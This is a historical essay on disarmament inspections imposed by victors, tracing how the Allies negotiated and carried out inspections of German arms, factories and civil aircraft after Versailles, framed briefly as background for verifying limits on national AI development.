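# Disarmament inspections imposed by victors, from Versailles to Iraq, and whether they could apply to AI

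## What imposed inspection is, and the terms set at Versailles

Several times in the twentieth century, the winners of a war banned the loser from having certain weapons, and sometimes the industries and research behind them, and then sent inspectors to check. Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991 are the best-known cases. The Allies also controlled German and Japanese science after 1945, and West Germany accepted arms limits in 1954, when its former enemies had decided that they wanted it rearmed. Inspection has come up again with advanced AI, because any government that wanted to restrict another country's AI work would need a way to check that the restriction was being followed.

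Imposed inspection is inspection that a state accepts under defeat or threat, and that the inspectors' own states do not undergo. In the 1920s, for example, French officers searched German arsenals without France having to open its own. Reciprocal inspection runs under rules that bind all parties alike, as when American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under their 1987 treaty. A baseline is a verified first count of what a state holds, against which inspectors check later counts. Without one, destroying 50,000 machine guns proves little, because nobody knows how many the army had to begin with. Long-term monitoring means checking, after disarmament is complete, that forbidden work does not start again, for example by returning every year to a former shell factory to confirm that it still makes ploughs. Dual-use goods, such as sporting rifles, can be used for both civilian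 and military purposes.

### When victors choose inspection

Most wars end without imposed inspections. In *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a United Nations study of arms control after wars, Tanner (1992) finds surprisingly few formal arrangements for such a violent century, and he gives practical reasons. An army that wins outright has usually destroyed or captured the loser's weapons already. A victor that occupies the whole country, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945, doesn't need a treaty to inspect its factories. After a limited war, the winner may lack the power to impose terms. Britain, for example, recovered the Falklands in 1982 but could not dictate the size of Argentina's forces.

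Victors find inspection attractive when the fighting stops before they have destroyed the loser's forces and they do not want to march on the capital. This was the case with Germany in November 1918. Its armies had lost, but they went home in good order, the General Staff still functioned, and the industry of the Ruhr was intact and in German hands. Fighting on would have meant heavy Allied losses in a country already sliding into revolution. Tanner's other example is Iraq in 1991. Total occupation would have exceeded the United Nations mandate and alarmed the other Arab states, and Tanner reports that Washington worried more about Iraq falling apart than rearming.

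So inspection is a much cheaper but considerably less certain substitute for more war. Victors want inspectors because the loser still has a government, an officer corps and factories, which are also what a state needs to hide things from inspectors. Tanner also holds that the coercion in such arrangements keeps them from ever maturing into lasting agreements, a strong claim given that the limits on West Germany ran until 1986.

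### How the Allies came to disarm Germany

The Allies had not fought the war to disarm Germany. The armistice of 11 November 1918 required the German army to surrender 5,000 guns and 25,000 machine guns, but it did not limit replacements or provide for inspection. Germany had asked for peace on the basis of President Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, the fourth of which called for "adequate guarantees given and taken" that all nations would reduce their armaments. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a history written for the American arms control agency, point out that this obligation applied to both sides and that the notes exchanged before the armistice did not change it.

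Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French commander of the Allied armies, wrote the first outline of German disarmament in January 1919, in a memorandum on the security of the Rhine. He argued that German military power rested on the size of the army, its equipment and the General Staff. He wanted controls on all three, and on military budgets, industrial investment, arms-making capacity and doctrine. But he did not believe that disarmament could replace Allied troops. When David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, proposed on 23 January an "immediate and drastic reduction" of the enemy's forces, Foch answered the next day that inspectors would "only be allowed to see what the Germans wished them to see". He said that the Allies could not seize every weapon or occupy every munitions factory, and that they should keep their own armies at full strength.

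Lloyd George replied that on this reasoning Germany could never be trusted and the armies could never go home. He mainly wanted to bring them home, since Foch was asking Britain for 1,700,000 men and British voters wanted an end to conscription. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the Allies decided to disarm Germany less as part of any plan for lasting peace than because they wanted to demobilise. No one really answered Foch's objection. Lloyd George had it sent to a committee whose task was to find the best way of disarming Germany, so the decision to disarm was already assumed.

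Louis Loucheur, a French minister, chaired the committee, whose members included Foch and Winston Churchill. Its report of 7 February proposed a smaller German army, fixed numbers of weapons, the destruction of Germany's capacity for war production, and supervision of the factories by an inter-Allied body. Tanner describes this supervision as a substitute for German good faith. Victors had capped defeated armies before, as Napoleon did with Prussia in 1808, but supervision by foreign inspectors was new, and most governments in 1919 still thought it incompatible with sovereignty. The committee dropped Foch's proposal to control military spending. Tanner considers this a serious omission, because Germany later spent heavily on military research that inspectors had no right to question.

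The report also lacked a reliable baseline. The Allies could list what Germany was allowed to keep, but they could not say how much it had to hand over without knowing how much it had, and their information was poor and contradictory. A further committee concluded that it was best to ask the German government.

Until then, everyone had assumed that disarmament would be a condition for renewing the armistice, and so temporary. Wilson disliked adding new demands to a truce, since the Allies might have to restart the war if Germany failed to meet them. He suggested a trade in which Germany would reduce its forces voluntarily and the Allies would cut their occupation army and relax the blockade. Georges Clemenceau, the French premier, refused to negotiate. Vittorio Orlando of Italy thought the Allies should make their demands as an order, "in a loud tone of voice". On 12 February the Allies moved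 disarmament out of the armistice and into the peace treaty, where they would impose it. According to Burns and Urquidi, disarmament became permanent mainly because the Allies could not agree on how to renew the armistice.

### From 400,000 men to 100,000

The Allies lowered the proposed size of the German army at almost every meeting. Tanner puts their starting figure at 400,000 men. Burns and Urquidi put it at 330,000, based on the number of rifles in the Loucheur report, and their figure is probably more reliable because we can see how they reached it. In early March a drafting committee under Foch proposed 200,000 conscripts serving one year each, plus 9,000 officers.

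Lloyd George objected that an intake of 200,000 men a year would give Germany two million trained men in a decade. He wanted volunteers serving twelve-year terms. Foch replied that long-serving professionals would form a far better core for a large army later. This was a fair point, but he could not explain why France preferred conscripts for itself. Each man was defending his own country's system of recruitment. Lloyd George said no general's opinion would move him, and his proposal was adopted.

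The ceiling then dropped to 140,000, on the argument that half of a short-service army is always in training, so fewer professionals could do the same work. Foch now called a limit of 100,000 "indispensable". General Tasker Bliss, the American military representative, admitted that any figure was guesswork but thought fewer than 140,000 men could not safely keep order in Germany. Clemenceau said France would probably have to face Germany alone, and that every German soldier meant more French ones. Lloyd George conceded that France had the strongest claim to decide, and the figure became 100,000.

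No one ever worked out what Germany needed for its own defence. Arthur Balfour, the British foreign secretary, noticed this and warned that Germany could fairly complain of being left at the mercy of even its small neighbours. Clemenceau told him that the new League of Nations would deal with the problem.

### The quarrel over how long inspection should last

All the Allies agreed that somebody should watch the Germans destroy their surplus weapons, but they disagreed over what should happen afterwards. The French distrusted the League and wanted the treaty to establish permanent inspection independent of it. Bliss answered that the American Senate would probably reject a treaty that kept American personnel abroad indefinitely. The American delegation also argued on legal grounds that the treaty would make Germany sovereign again, and that a sovereign state could submit to outside control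 only through a body to which it belonged, which meant the League with Germany as a member. The British objected that continued control would breed the animosities that the peace was supposed to end.

The British and Americans prevailed on 17 March, so inspectors would supervise only the clauses that carried a deadline, and the last deadline was 31 March 1920. A French draft of 2 April would have let any signatory that suspected a violation go to the Council of the League, which would then "at once proceed to verify the facts stated", without a vote. Wilson thought this superfluous, since members could already bring violations to the Council's attention. Burns and Urquidi think he missed the point, and they are surely right, because the French wanted the Council to have a duty to act. Wilson's compromise of 17 April obliged Germany to respond to any inquiry that the Council thought necessary.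 The French then secured majority voting, so that one member friendly to Germany could not block an inquiry. They also regained a right of outside investigation, although Burns and Urquidi could not establish when or how it returned to the text.

The limits on Germany had no end date because, according to Tanner, Clemenceau refused to sign a treaty in which they expired. The inspectors were temporary, but the League could also investigate if it chose to.

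### What the inspectors could do

Part V of the Treaty of Versailles, Articles 159 to 213, contains the military, naval and air clauses. It limited the German army to 100,000 men, dissolved the General Staff, and banned tanks, submarines, chemical weapons and military aircraft. The drafters had particular trouble drawing a line between military and civil flying. Germany could make arms only in factories that the Allies had approved. Some clauses covered knowledge as well as hardware. Article 172 gave Germany three months to disclose the nature and manufacture of the explosives and toxic substances it had used or prepared in the war, and Article 177 barred universities, and even shooting and touring clubs, from involvement in military matters.

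Articles 203 to 210, which the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* reproduces with notes, created separate commissions for the army, the navy and the air force. The largest was the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, or Control Commission. Its members could travel "as often as they think desirable" to "any point whatever in German territory". They needed no warrant, gave no reasons, and could go beyond the sites Germany had declared. Germany had to supply a liaison officer and any information and documents the Control Commission judged necessary, including copies of laws and regulations. Germany also had to provide the labour and materials for destroying its own weapons, and under Article 207 it paid for the commissions' upkeep and all their working expenses.

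Under the treaty, Germany would first report its stocks, fortress guns and arms factories. The inspectors would then take delivery of the surplus at places they chose and supervise its destruction. Tanner interprets this process as including a baseline inspection to verify the German figures. The articles do not specify one as a separate step, though the inspectors' freedom of movement would have allowed it.

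These powers covered a very wide area but only for a limited time. Under Article 203 the commissions controlled only the clauses "for the execution of which a time-limit is prescribed". On a strict reading, they could not police a ban with no deadline, such as the one on importing tanks, once the surplus had gone. Long-term monitoring fell to the League under Article 213, which the U.S. State Department's *General articles* prints in full. While the treaty remained in force, Germany had to give "every facility" for any investigation that the League's Council considered necessary. The article gave the Council no staff, no programme of visits and no access without a vote. The Council never used the right against Germany.

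### The promise of general disarmament, and Germany's three conditions

On 26 April, with the military terms all but settled, Wilson suggested that Germany would find them "more acceptable" if the Allies presented them as preparing the way for a worldwide limitation of armaments. The others agreed without discussion. The preamble to Part V accordingly has Germany undertake to observe the clauses in order "to render possible the initiation of a general limitation" of the armaments of all nations. (Tanner places this sentence in the Covenant of the League, but it stands at the head of Part V. The Covenant has its own, looser statement in Article 8, that peace requires the reduction of national armaments.)

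This is a weak promise, because only Germany undertakes anything in the sentence. It mentions limiting other nations' arms only as part of its purpose, and gives no figures, date or body responsible for doing so. Advocates of disarmament nevertheless argued that it bound the Allies to negotiate. Germans could add that their country had laid down its arms on the strength of Point Four, which called for guarantees "given and taken". The Allies had included the sentence to make a one-sided arrangement easier to accept, and German governments later quoted it back to them.

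The Allies gave Germany no seat at the conference, only the chance to comment in writing. The delegation's observations, which the U.S. State Department's *Correspondence With the German Delegation Regarding the Terms of Peace* dates to 29 May, came close to accepting the numbers. Philipp Scheidemann, the head of the German government, had already told an interviewer that he accepted an army of 100,000, and that Germany would disarm completely on land and sea if other nations did the same; the Evening Post (1919) ran this as *Counter-Proposals*. According to Tanner, the delegation attached three conditions to the disarmament clauses:

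- The League must admit Germany.
- The League's other members must reduce their armaments and abolish conscription within two years.
- There must be no international supervision of German disarmament.

The first two would have made the imposed arrangement more reciprocal. The last would have removed the means of checking compliance, which no French government could have accepted. The Allies declined to negotiate on any of them. They could not accede "at present" to German membership of the League, according to a June 1919 report reprinted by the Church Times (2019). The Spectator (1919) summarised their reply as saying that Germany was to blame for the arms race and so must begin to reduce its armaments, "as the Allies hope to do hereafter". Germany did win a slower timetable, which required it to cut its army to 200,000 men within three months and 100,000 by the end of March 1920.

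### What the text left open

Part V contains no procedure for declaring Germany disarmed. The inspectors' mandate ended once the clauses with deadlines had been carried out, but the treaty does not specify who would certify this, by what standard, or what would happen if the work was unfinished by 31 March 1920. Germany could argue that substantial completion was enough. France, which had wanted permanent inspection but failed to secure it in March 1919, could get much the same result by never agreeing that the work was finished. The decision fell to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied diplomatic body in Paris to which the Control Commission answered, and the inspectors stayed until 31 January 1927. Part V also did not define "war material", so the status of a dual-use item depended on the officer inspecting it.

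Part V of the treaty, including Article 213, also set no penalty for violations. The Control Commission could make demands, inspect and report, and the League's Council could investigate. Even the French draft of 2 April, the toughest version considered, went no further than verifying the facts. Any further action would need a new decision by governments that already disagreed about how dangerous Germany was. Those governments did have an army on the Rhine, and they later delayed part of its withdrawal because Germany had not finished disarming.

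## Inspecting Germany, 1919–1927

At the German government's request, the Control Commission made its first inspections in September 1919, four months before the Treaty of Versailles came into force. According to Tanner, the government hoped that a few trial visits would keep the whole process to the three months that the draft treaty allowed, but the inspectors stayed for more than seven years.

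### Who the inspectors were

General Charles Nollet of France ran the Control Commission from Berlin. Camille Walch, also French, was president from 1 July 1924 until the commission ended, according to Dodis' *Military Inter-Allied Commission of Control*, an entry in a database of Swiss diplomatic documents. The commission had three sub-commissions. Effectives checked how many men Germany had under arms. Armaments, headed by the British general Sir Francis Bingham, dealt with weapons and the factories that made them. Fortifications supervised the dismantling of forts. Separate commissions, both under British officers, inspected the navy and the air force.

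Accounts of the staff's size differ. Tanner's text gives about 400 officers and 1,000 other personnel for all three services, but his chart lists 291 officers, 88 interpreters and 654 inspectors. Burns and Urquidi take their figure of 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men from Nollet's book. The chart and Nollet's figure both total a little over 1,030 people, so they probably describe the same staff sorted in different ways. The figure of 400 officers can't cover all three services, because the air commission alone started with 258. General J. H. Morgan, a British member of Effectives, thought the commissions were far too small, and Burns and Urquidi agree.

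The United States was supposed to send officers, but the Senate refused to ratify the treaty and French officers took the American places. By Tanner's count, this gave France four of the nine votes on the Control Commission's council (his chart shows three of eight). With four of nine, France needed only Belgium's vote for a majority. The German government tried to get round the French by dealing directly with the Conference of Ambassadors, until the Allies stopped this in 1922. The British were also annoyed, and in 1923 the Conference replaced majority voting with unanimity, which gave British officers a veto. Tanner says the work slowed considerably afterwards, but it is hard to know how much the new rule contributed, because the occupation of the Ruhr stopped nearly all inspections in the same year.

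The Control Commission's inspectors had less power than its English name implies. Burns and Urquidi point out that the French *contrôle* means checking or auditing, whereas the English "control" suggests command. An inspector who found a hidden gun could demand its surrender, but if the Germans refused, the Commission had to ask its superiors for help. Its reports went to a committee of Allied officers at Versailles under Marshal Foch, then to the Conference of Ambassadors, and on major questions to the heads of government. Foch's committee usually took the French view of Germany, but some of the inspectors working there did not.

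### From declaration to scrap

Once Germany had sent in its declarations, Allied officers visited the depots, barracks and factories. A German liaison officer normally went with them, which gave the Germans a simple way to delay them. The liaison officer might fail to appear, or disappear halfway through, and the barracks commander would then refuse to let the inspectors in without him. At other times the liaison officers said they needed permission from a higher authority or feared a crowd would attack the inspectors.

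German workers then broke up the surplus weapons at the collection points while Allied officers watched. The work went slowly, partly because Germany had few machines that could break up the largest weapons. In late 1920, Italy raised the question of cutting the inspection staff. The British War Office's letter to the Foreign Office, *Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control in Germany* (1920), ruled out any early reduction because too much surrendered material still had to be destroyed.

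Some of the war material was sold instead of scrapped. In February 1920 the peace conference asked the Reparation Commission, which collected Germany's payments for war damage, to sell whatever civilian industry could use, and the inspectors picked out the suitable items. The U.S. State Department's *Armament, munitions and material*, a set of notes on the weapons clauses, puts the resulting credit to Germany at 45 million gold marks by the end of 1922, about twice the 21.8 million that the State Department gives as the cost of the Control Commission. Other estimates of what inspection cost Germany are higher. Tanner gives 38 million marks by 1924, and TIME's *Momentous Transition*, an article on the inspectors' departure, gives $15 million, or roughly 63 million marks. The State Department's cost figure comes from the reparation accounts and is probably the most reliable, though it may leave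 out costs that Germany paid directly.

Factories took the longest to disarm. Those that the Allies had not approved for arms work had three months to stop it, and their owners had to surrender any machinery designed specially for weapons. The owners could then use the buildings to make civilian goods, but they found reasons to delay. Krupp, the steel and arms firm in Essen, began to demolish its gun-making plants only on 20 October 1925, more than five years after the original deadline.

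### Why there was never a baseline

The Allies had hoped to check Germany's declarations against a count of their own, but they arrived too late to make one. The treaty came into force nearly seven months after it was signed, mainly because nobody knew what the Americans would do. In the meantime, the German army demobilised without Allied supervision and hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands. The German government also said it had already destroyed large quantities of weapons. The inspectors had no way to verify this, and the two sides argued about it for years.

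The next best thing would have been the German army's own records from November 1918. The Allies were still asking for these in September 1922, and their June 1925 list of German defaults included missing documents on weapons stocks. TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, a newspaper column, cites a 1944 study which found that the inspectors' greatest difficulty was getting reliable data, because the German government knowingly allowed concealment. The study concluded that only a complete and prolonged military occupation could have solved the problem. This may well be right, although the Allies were planning such an occupation in 1944. The Allies were also largely to blame for the delay in 1919.

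The quantities destroyed were enormous all the same. By the spring of 1922, according to a New York Times report that Tanner quotes, Germany had destroyed:

- 5,855,000 rifles and carbines
- 104,000 machine guns
- 35,700,000 loaded shells and mines
- 14,800,000 grenades

The State Department's notes also reproduce the totals that Hitler announced on 16 March 1935, the day he brought back conscription: 6,007,000 rifles and carbines and 130,558 machine guns. He had no reason to understate them, because he wanted to show that Germany had met its obligations. If both sets of figures are roughly right, about 97 per cent of the rifles and about 80 per cent of the machine guns that Germany ever surrendered had gone by the spring of 1922. Nobody could convert these into percentages of the original stock, because there was no baseline.

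### What counted as war material

Part V did not define "war material", so the Conference of Ambassadors left the question to the inspectors. Morgan asked whether field kitchens, ambulances and lorries counted. An ingot of gun steel that had been forged but not yet bored into a barrel was even harder to classify. Nitrogen compounds went into both fertiliser and gunpowder. Bingham's officers distinguished sporting rifles from military ones, but he admitted that the machinery for making the two was "practically the same".

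According to the TribLive column, the Germans claimed civilian uses for their equipment, saying that flamethrowers were for killing insects and that range finders measured the height of clouds. The inspectors could also overreach. Naval officers found a German firm making conning towers for submarines, supposedly for a Dutch customer, and reported this as a breach of the ban on building submarines. Burns and Urquidi consider the charge tenuous at best, because the treaty did not mention parts for export.

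In June 1922 the Conference of Ambassadors confirmed all the Control Commission's decisions to date, but made concessions on cars, railway equipment, tools and clothing other than uniforms. Deciding case by case was practical for objects that an officer could classify by sight. It was much less useful for factories, where a lathe could make tractor parts on the day of the visit and shell cases a month later.

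### Resident inspectors and paid informers

The Allies wanted inspectors to stay at the most important factories. The German government objected that the treaty allowed visits "as often as they think desirable", and that living in a private factory was not a visit. This was a reasonable reading of the text, but Foch overruled it, and the Control Commission stationed eight officers permanently in Essen to watch the main arms works. The Germans kept protesting, without success. Krupp meanwhile continued to make weapons for a time. In 1920 Bingham reported that Essen was manufacturing 77-millimetre guns, which he described as a small incident.

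Inspectors elsewhere relied on informers. A secret report by the Armaments sub-commission authorised rewards of up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever an informer helped to find, with a ceiling of 10,000 marks per case. The money came from funds that the German government had to advance. If the ceiling was in paper marks, inflation had made it almost worthless by the end of 1922.

Tanner says that the Control Commission claimed to have received 20 million denunciations. This cannot be right, because it would mean about one for every three people in Germany, or 600 for every inspection the Commission made. Somebody has probably misread a figure. But there is no reason to doubt that denunciations led to finds, and inspectors did discover some large caches, including 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns at a single plant in Saxony.

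Germans already hated the inspectors as a reminder of defeat, and rewards for informing on neighbours did not help. A slogan of the time, *Wehrlos, ehrlos*, equated being defenceless with being without honour. The inspectors were also closing factories while several hundred thousand demobilised soldiers were looking for work. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt on 24 October 1922 and at Passau on 22 November, and Germany paid a fine of £50,000. (Tanner dates these attacks to 1924, but he cites Burns and Urquidi, who take the 1922 dates from Bingham's account, written in 1923.) Bingham stressed that the attacks were exceptional and that the work as a whole had gone smoothly. But in January 1921 his naval colleagues had reported that obstruction, especially by liaison officers, had almost stopped the destruction of naval material.

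### Bad faith, or a lack of goodwill

Disarmament had barely begun when the deadline of 31 March 1920 passed. The Kapp Putsch, a failed right-wing coup in Berlin, and an uprising in the Ruhr had stopped it that month. Tanner thinks the government was also stalling in the hope that the Allies would soften the terms.

The Allies agreed that Germany was late in disarming but disagreed about why. At Boulogne in June 1920, Foch's committee drafted a protocol that accused the German government of "bad faith". Lloyd George objected, and the inspectors' reports did not settle the matter because the heads of the sub-commissions disagreed. Bingham thought that the government and people wanted to disarm quickly but that internal chaos was preventing them. The head of Fortifications described passive obstruction that gave way only under pressure. The head of Effectives thought that the government had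 made an effort. In the end the Allies replaced "bad faith" with "lack of goodwill".

The wording mattered because it implied different remedies: extending the deadlines if Germany was unable to comply, or occupying more territory if it was unwilling. Britain and Italy tended to think Germany was unable, and France and Belgium that it was unwilling. Inspectors could not tell which was correct by counting rifles, and both explanations were probably true of different people. Bingham believed that some German officers would seize on any reading of the treaty that let them keep more weapons.

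The Allies met the Germans face to face at Spa, in Belgium, in July 1920. General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the German army, asked for fifteen months to cut it to 100,000 men. Foch's committee would have given him less than two. Lloyd George proposed a deadline of 1 January 1921, and the others accepted it. The army met this deadline, but much else remained undone, including disarming the *Einwohnerwehren*, armed civilian guards that were strongest in Bavaria and East Prussia.

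### The London Ultimatum

In the London Ultimatum of 5 May 1921, the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless Germany immediately accepted their demands on reparations and disarmament. The threat was credible because Allied troops had occupied Düsseldorf, Duisburg and Ruhrort in March over missed payments. Germany gave in. By August, Foch's committee, which rarely praised Germany, reported that the designated weapons had all been destroyed and that stocks of arms and ammunition were down to treaty levels.

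Tanner gives the ultimatum much of the credit for this. He may be giving it too much for the regular army and its weapons, since Foch's committee had reported the previous December that the army was already down to 100,000 men and that the destruction of weapons was proceeding normally. His claim is stronger for the civilian guards and paramilitary groups, which local governments were protecting. These groups gave up their weapons only after a series of ultimatums, and even then the Control Commission had to drop its original demand that they dissolve. In August, Foch's committee was still complaining about other armed associations, the police and the slow conversion of factories.

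The Germans now regarded their obligations as fulfilled and asked the inspectors to leave. On 29 September 1922 the Allies offered to replace the Control Commission with a smaller committee of guarantee, as they had already done for aircraft, if Germany first settled five points:

- It had to reorganise its police, which were too much like soldiers.
- It had to finish converting certain factories.
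- It had to hand over the rest of its surplus war material.
- It had to produce the figures for its stocks at the armistice.
- It had to put into effect laws against conscription and the arms trade.

Germany replied that any further supervision belonged to the League of Nations. The two sides were still negotiating when French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr.

### How the occupation of the Ruhr stopped inspection

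France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 because Germany had defaulted on reparations, not because of anything the inspectors had found. Germany responded with passive resistance, which included refusing to admit French or Belgian inspectors. The Control Commission managed three visits without them that year. The British then declined to continue without their colleagues, and inspections stopped until September 1924, except for two days of visits that January.

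The threat to occupy the Ruhr had helped disarmament, but the occupation itself stopped inspection for twenty months. Inspectors need somebody to unlock doors and find records, and once the French army was in the Ruhr, German officials had much less to lose by refusing. Britain opposed the occupation, so the Allies also lost the united front that had made the ultimatum of 1921 credible. This is weaker evidence against force than it may appear, since the Allies never tried occupying territory purely to enforce Part V.

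The Control Commission made 33,381 control visits. According to Tanner's chart, they took place over thirty-nine and a half months of inspections, an average of about 28 a day. The Commission itself existed for more than twice that long.

### The general inspection of 1924–25

Passive resistance ended in late 1923, but the Germans did not want the inspectors back. They said that Germany was effectively disarmed, and that the Allies had never made full compliance with every clause a condition for leaving. They would accept one last inspection, limited to the five points, by a new body with "non-controversial" members. The Allies accepted the limit to the five points and refused the rest. On 28 May 1924 they gave Germany thirty days to agree.

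A change of government in Paris helped. Édouard Herriot replaced the hard-line Raymond Poincaré in June and went to see Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister. They promised to withdraw the Control Commission once Germany had met the five points. Germany accepted a general inspection on 30 June, the last possible day, and said it expected the inspectors to leave afterwards. The Allies said this would depend on what the inspectors found.

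The inspection ran from 8 September 1924 to 25 January 1925. The teams made nearly 800 visits in the first six weeks and more than 2,000 altogether. They met few violent incidents but a good deal of passive opposition, especially at the defence ministry and in the patriotic associations.

Tanner reports that Germany had complied with the terms in 95 per cent of cases, citing a German working paper of 1990. That percentage depends on what counts as a case, and it gives a late inventory the same weight as a secret General Staff. Burns and Urquidi present the same inspection as one that Germany failed, because it had not corrected most of the defaults on the 1922 list and had acquired many new ones. Both accounts can be true if Germany had met the great majority of the detailed requirements but kept the few things that would help it rebuild an army.

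### Cologne

Under the treaty, Allied troops were to leave the Rhineland in stages, starting with the northern zone around Cologne on 10 January 1925. On 5 January, with the inspection still going on, the Allies announced that they were staying. They cited six defaults. Four were left over from 1922 and concerned the police, the factories, the surplus material and the missing laws. The other two were the inspectors' findings that the army had revived the General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits. These two worried the French most, because Part V had tried to abolish both trained reserves and a staff to command them.

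The German government protested, fairly, that it could not correct violations the Allies had described only in general terms. The Allies took another five months to produce the details, partly because they were arguing about what to do with them. Britain was willing to leave Cologne once Germany had made enough progress, but France wanted Germany to comply fully first, because it considered the troops on the Rhine essential to its security. The Germans suspected that the French really wanted the territory.

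The Allies finally sent their full list of defaults in June 1925, with thirteen headings and several dozen specific charges. They said that, taken together, the defaults would allow Germany "to reconstitute an army modelled on the principle of a nation in arms". In a report that Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) summarised from a Reuter dispatch, the Control Commission accused the Germans of hiding surplus weapons and the military training of young people. But the Allies promised to evacuate Cologne once Germany had dealt with the list, and said the inspectors could then leave.

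### Why the inspectors left

The breakthrough came from diplomacy rather than inspection. At Locarno in October 1925, Germany, France and Belgium agreed to respect their common borders, with Britain and Italy as guarantors. During the negotiations, France withdrew from the Ruhr and Germany appointed a general to work with the Control Commission. Krupp started its demolitions that October. Three days later, Germany answered the Allied charges with a list of what it had done, what it would do by 15 November, and what it found especially difficult. Even Foch's committee acknowledged "genuine efforts". It considered only three matters unresolved, though they were important ones: the General Staff, the strength of the police and the secret military associations.

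The Allies decided to leave Cologne anyway, and the last troops left the northern zone on 31 January 1926. Allied troops stayed in the rest of the Rhineland until 1930, though Tanner mistakes the 1926 withdrawal for the end of the whole occupation.

Removing the inspectors took another year, during which Germany made little progress on the remaining defaults and the Allies found new ones. Germany was modernising its eastern forts at Königsberg, Küstrin, Glogau and Lötzen, although the treaty required it to keep them "in their existing state". The Germans argued that this meant the forts' existing defensive value, which they could maintain only by improving the forts as artillery improved. The Allies also renewed their complaints about short-term recruits and arms exports. France wanted the League to keep permanent inspectors in the Rhineland, a demand it had failed to win in 1919. Aristide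 Briand, the French foreign minister, eventually dropped the demand after Germany and Britain opposed it.

On 12 December 1926 the governments agreed at Geneva to withdraw the Control Commission on 31 January 1927. The U.S. State Department notes that more than a hundred questions had been open in June 1925 and that the governments had since settled more than half of them by agreement. They left the forts and the definition of war material to the diplomats. Days earlier, the Manchester Guardian had reported that the German army was producing forbidden weapons in the Soviet Union, but the report did not change the decision.

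Morgan later described the withdrawal as a concession to Germany in return for Locarno. This seems broadly right, though the Allies had other reasons too. Britain was impatient to finish, and Germany now sat on the League's Council, the body that was supposed to supervise it. Tanner adds that the Allies had come to fear an alliance between Germany and the Soviet Union more than German breaches of Part V. TIME reported that Foch had certified Germany's full compliance, but said that this was untrue and that Foch knew it better than anyone. The magazine still approved, on the grounds that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe.

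Burns and Urquidi, relying on later research in captured German documents, say that the inspectors missed no significant evasion, even if they missed many details. But they also say that the Allies did not know about the first German deals with the Soviet Union, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. They sensibly warn that people who break treaties may not leave written evidence.

The dispute over the forts led to one last round of inspections. The Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88 of the new works, Germany offered 20, and they settled on 28. The Allies then wanted to send an inspection team to verify the demolition, but Germany refused to let one back into the country. It did accept visits by individual technical experts, who confirmed by mid-1927 that Germany had demolished all 28.

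## Limits on German civil aircraft, 1919–1926

The officers who inspected the German army judged dual-use goods one at a time. The air inspectors began much the same way, but in 1922 the Allies gave them a list of technical limits, and any German aircraft that exceeded one of them counted as military. This was the earliest attempt to have inspectors separate a whole civil technology from its military use.

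Civil and military aircraft were hard to separate because most airlines were flying old war planes. In March 1920, a British air minister told Parliament that most civil aircraft in Britain were adapted war types (Hansard, 1920). If an airline could turn a reconnaissance plane into an airliner, an air force could presumably turn it back.

### The air clauses

The US State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)* contains the treaty's terms, with notes. Article 198 permanently barred Germany from having a military or naval air force. It let Germany keep up to 100 unarmed seaplanes to search for mines until 1 October 1919, but that date passed before the treaty came into force. Article 202 gave Germany three months to hand over its military aircraft, engines and airships. Article 201 banned the manufacture and import of all aircraft, engines and parts for six months, with no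 exception for civil ones.

The clauses set no limits on civil aircraft after those six months and did not define the term. The German delegation had offered to accept any restriction on flying that every member of the League also accepted, but the Allies did not take up the offer.

### A register of approved aircraft

The Inter-Allied Aeronautical Commission of Control enforced the clauses under a British officer, Air Commodore Edward Masterman. It had 257 people in Berlin and 91 in Stuttgart, Munich and Dresden, according to *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke, 2019), a history of German aircraft registration.

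The Commission held that every aircraft built to a military order belonged to the Allies, even if an airline had since bought it. Germany had registered about 600 civil aircraft by then, nearly all of them ex-military. To keep some of them flying, the German authorities proposed replacing the register with a new one, open only to aircraft the Commission had approved. The Commission agreed in May 1920 and allowed 145 ex-military machines. The owners had to buy them again at a price set by the Allies, because the Allies held that the German government had never had the right to sell them. Many small companies couldn't afford to pay twice and closed.

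The inspectors were already suspicious of the largest airline, Deutsche Luft-Reederei, because its 62 aircraft seemed far too many for the few routes it flew. Vocke explains that the airline needed so many because its old aircraft broke down constantly. But the inspectors had good reason to worry. Vocke also reports that the German army, which no longer had aircraft of its own, borrowed airliners for courier and observation flights when putting down unrest, and received regular lists of the airliners' locations.

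### How six months became twenty-eight

The manufacturing ban should have ended on 10 July 1920. In June the Allies, meeting at Boulogne, decided that Germany still owed them 1,400 aircraft and 5,000 engines and had kept building new ones. They extended the ban until three months after Germany had delivered everything. Article 201 gave them no power to extend it, so the German government had a sound legal complaint, though it had missed the deadline for handing over the aircraft.

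In January 1921 the Conference of Ambassadors sent Germany six demands on aviation. They included acceptance of the longer ban, payment of 25 million marks for illegally exported aircraft material, a ban on police aircraft, and recognition of whatever definition of a civil aircraft the Allies might later adopt. Germany refused at first, but accepted all six in May under the London Ultimatum.

The Aeronautical Commission's final report, as Vocke summarises it, describes a good deal of cheating. Companies cut the approval stamps out of crashed aircraft and fitted them into better ones of the same type. They filed the numbers off engines and stamped on false ones. During inspections, the approved aircraft stood outside the hangars while newer ones were hidden in the buildings next door. Inspectors also found spare engines behind false walls. A Fokker D VII, a wartime fighter that the Allies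 were looking for, flew weather observations at Hamburg for years without registration, because officially it never left the airfield zone.

The inspectors also destroyed aircraft that they had already approved. In February 1921 they ordered the scrapping of four aircraft belonging to an airline in Baden, six months after releasing them. This was partly because the airline had flown over neutral and occupied territory, which was hard to avoid from its base at Lörrach, on the Swiss border. The destruction ended in a mock funeral with speeches abusing the Allies, which the Commission indignantly recorded. The company soon went into liquidation. Vocke describes a vicious circle in which Allied pressure made the Germans more stubborn, and their evasions delayed the end of the ban.

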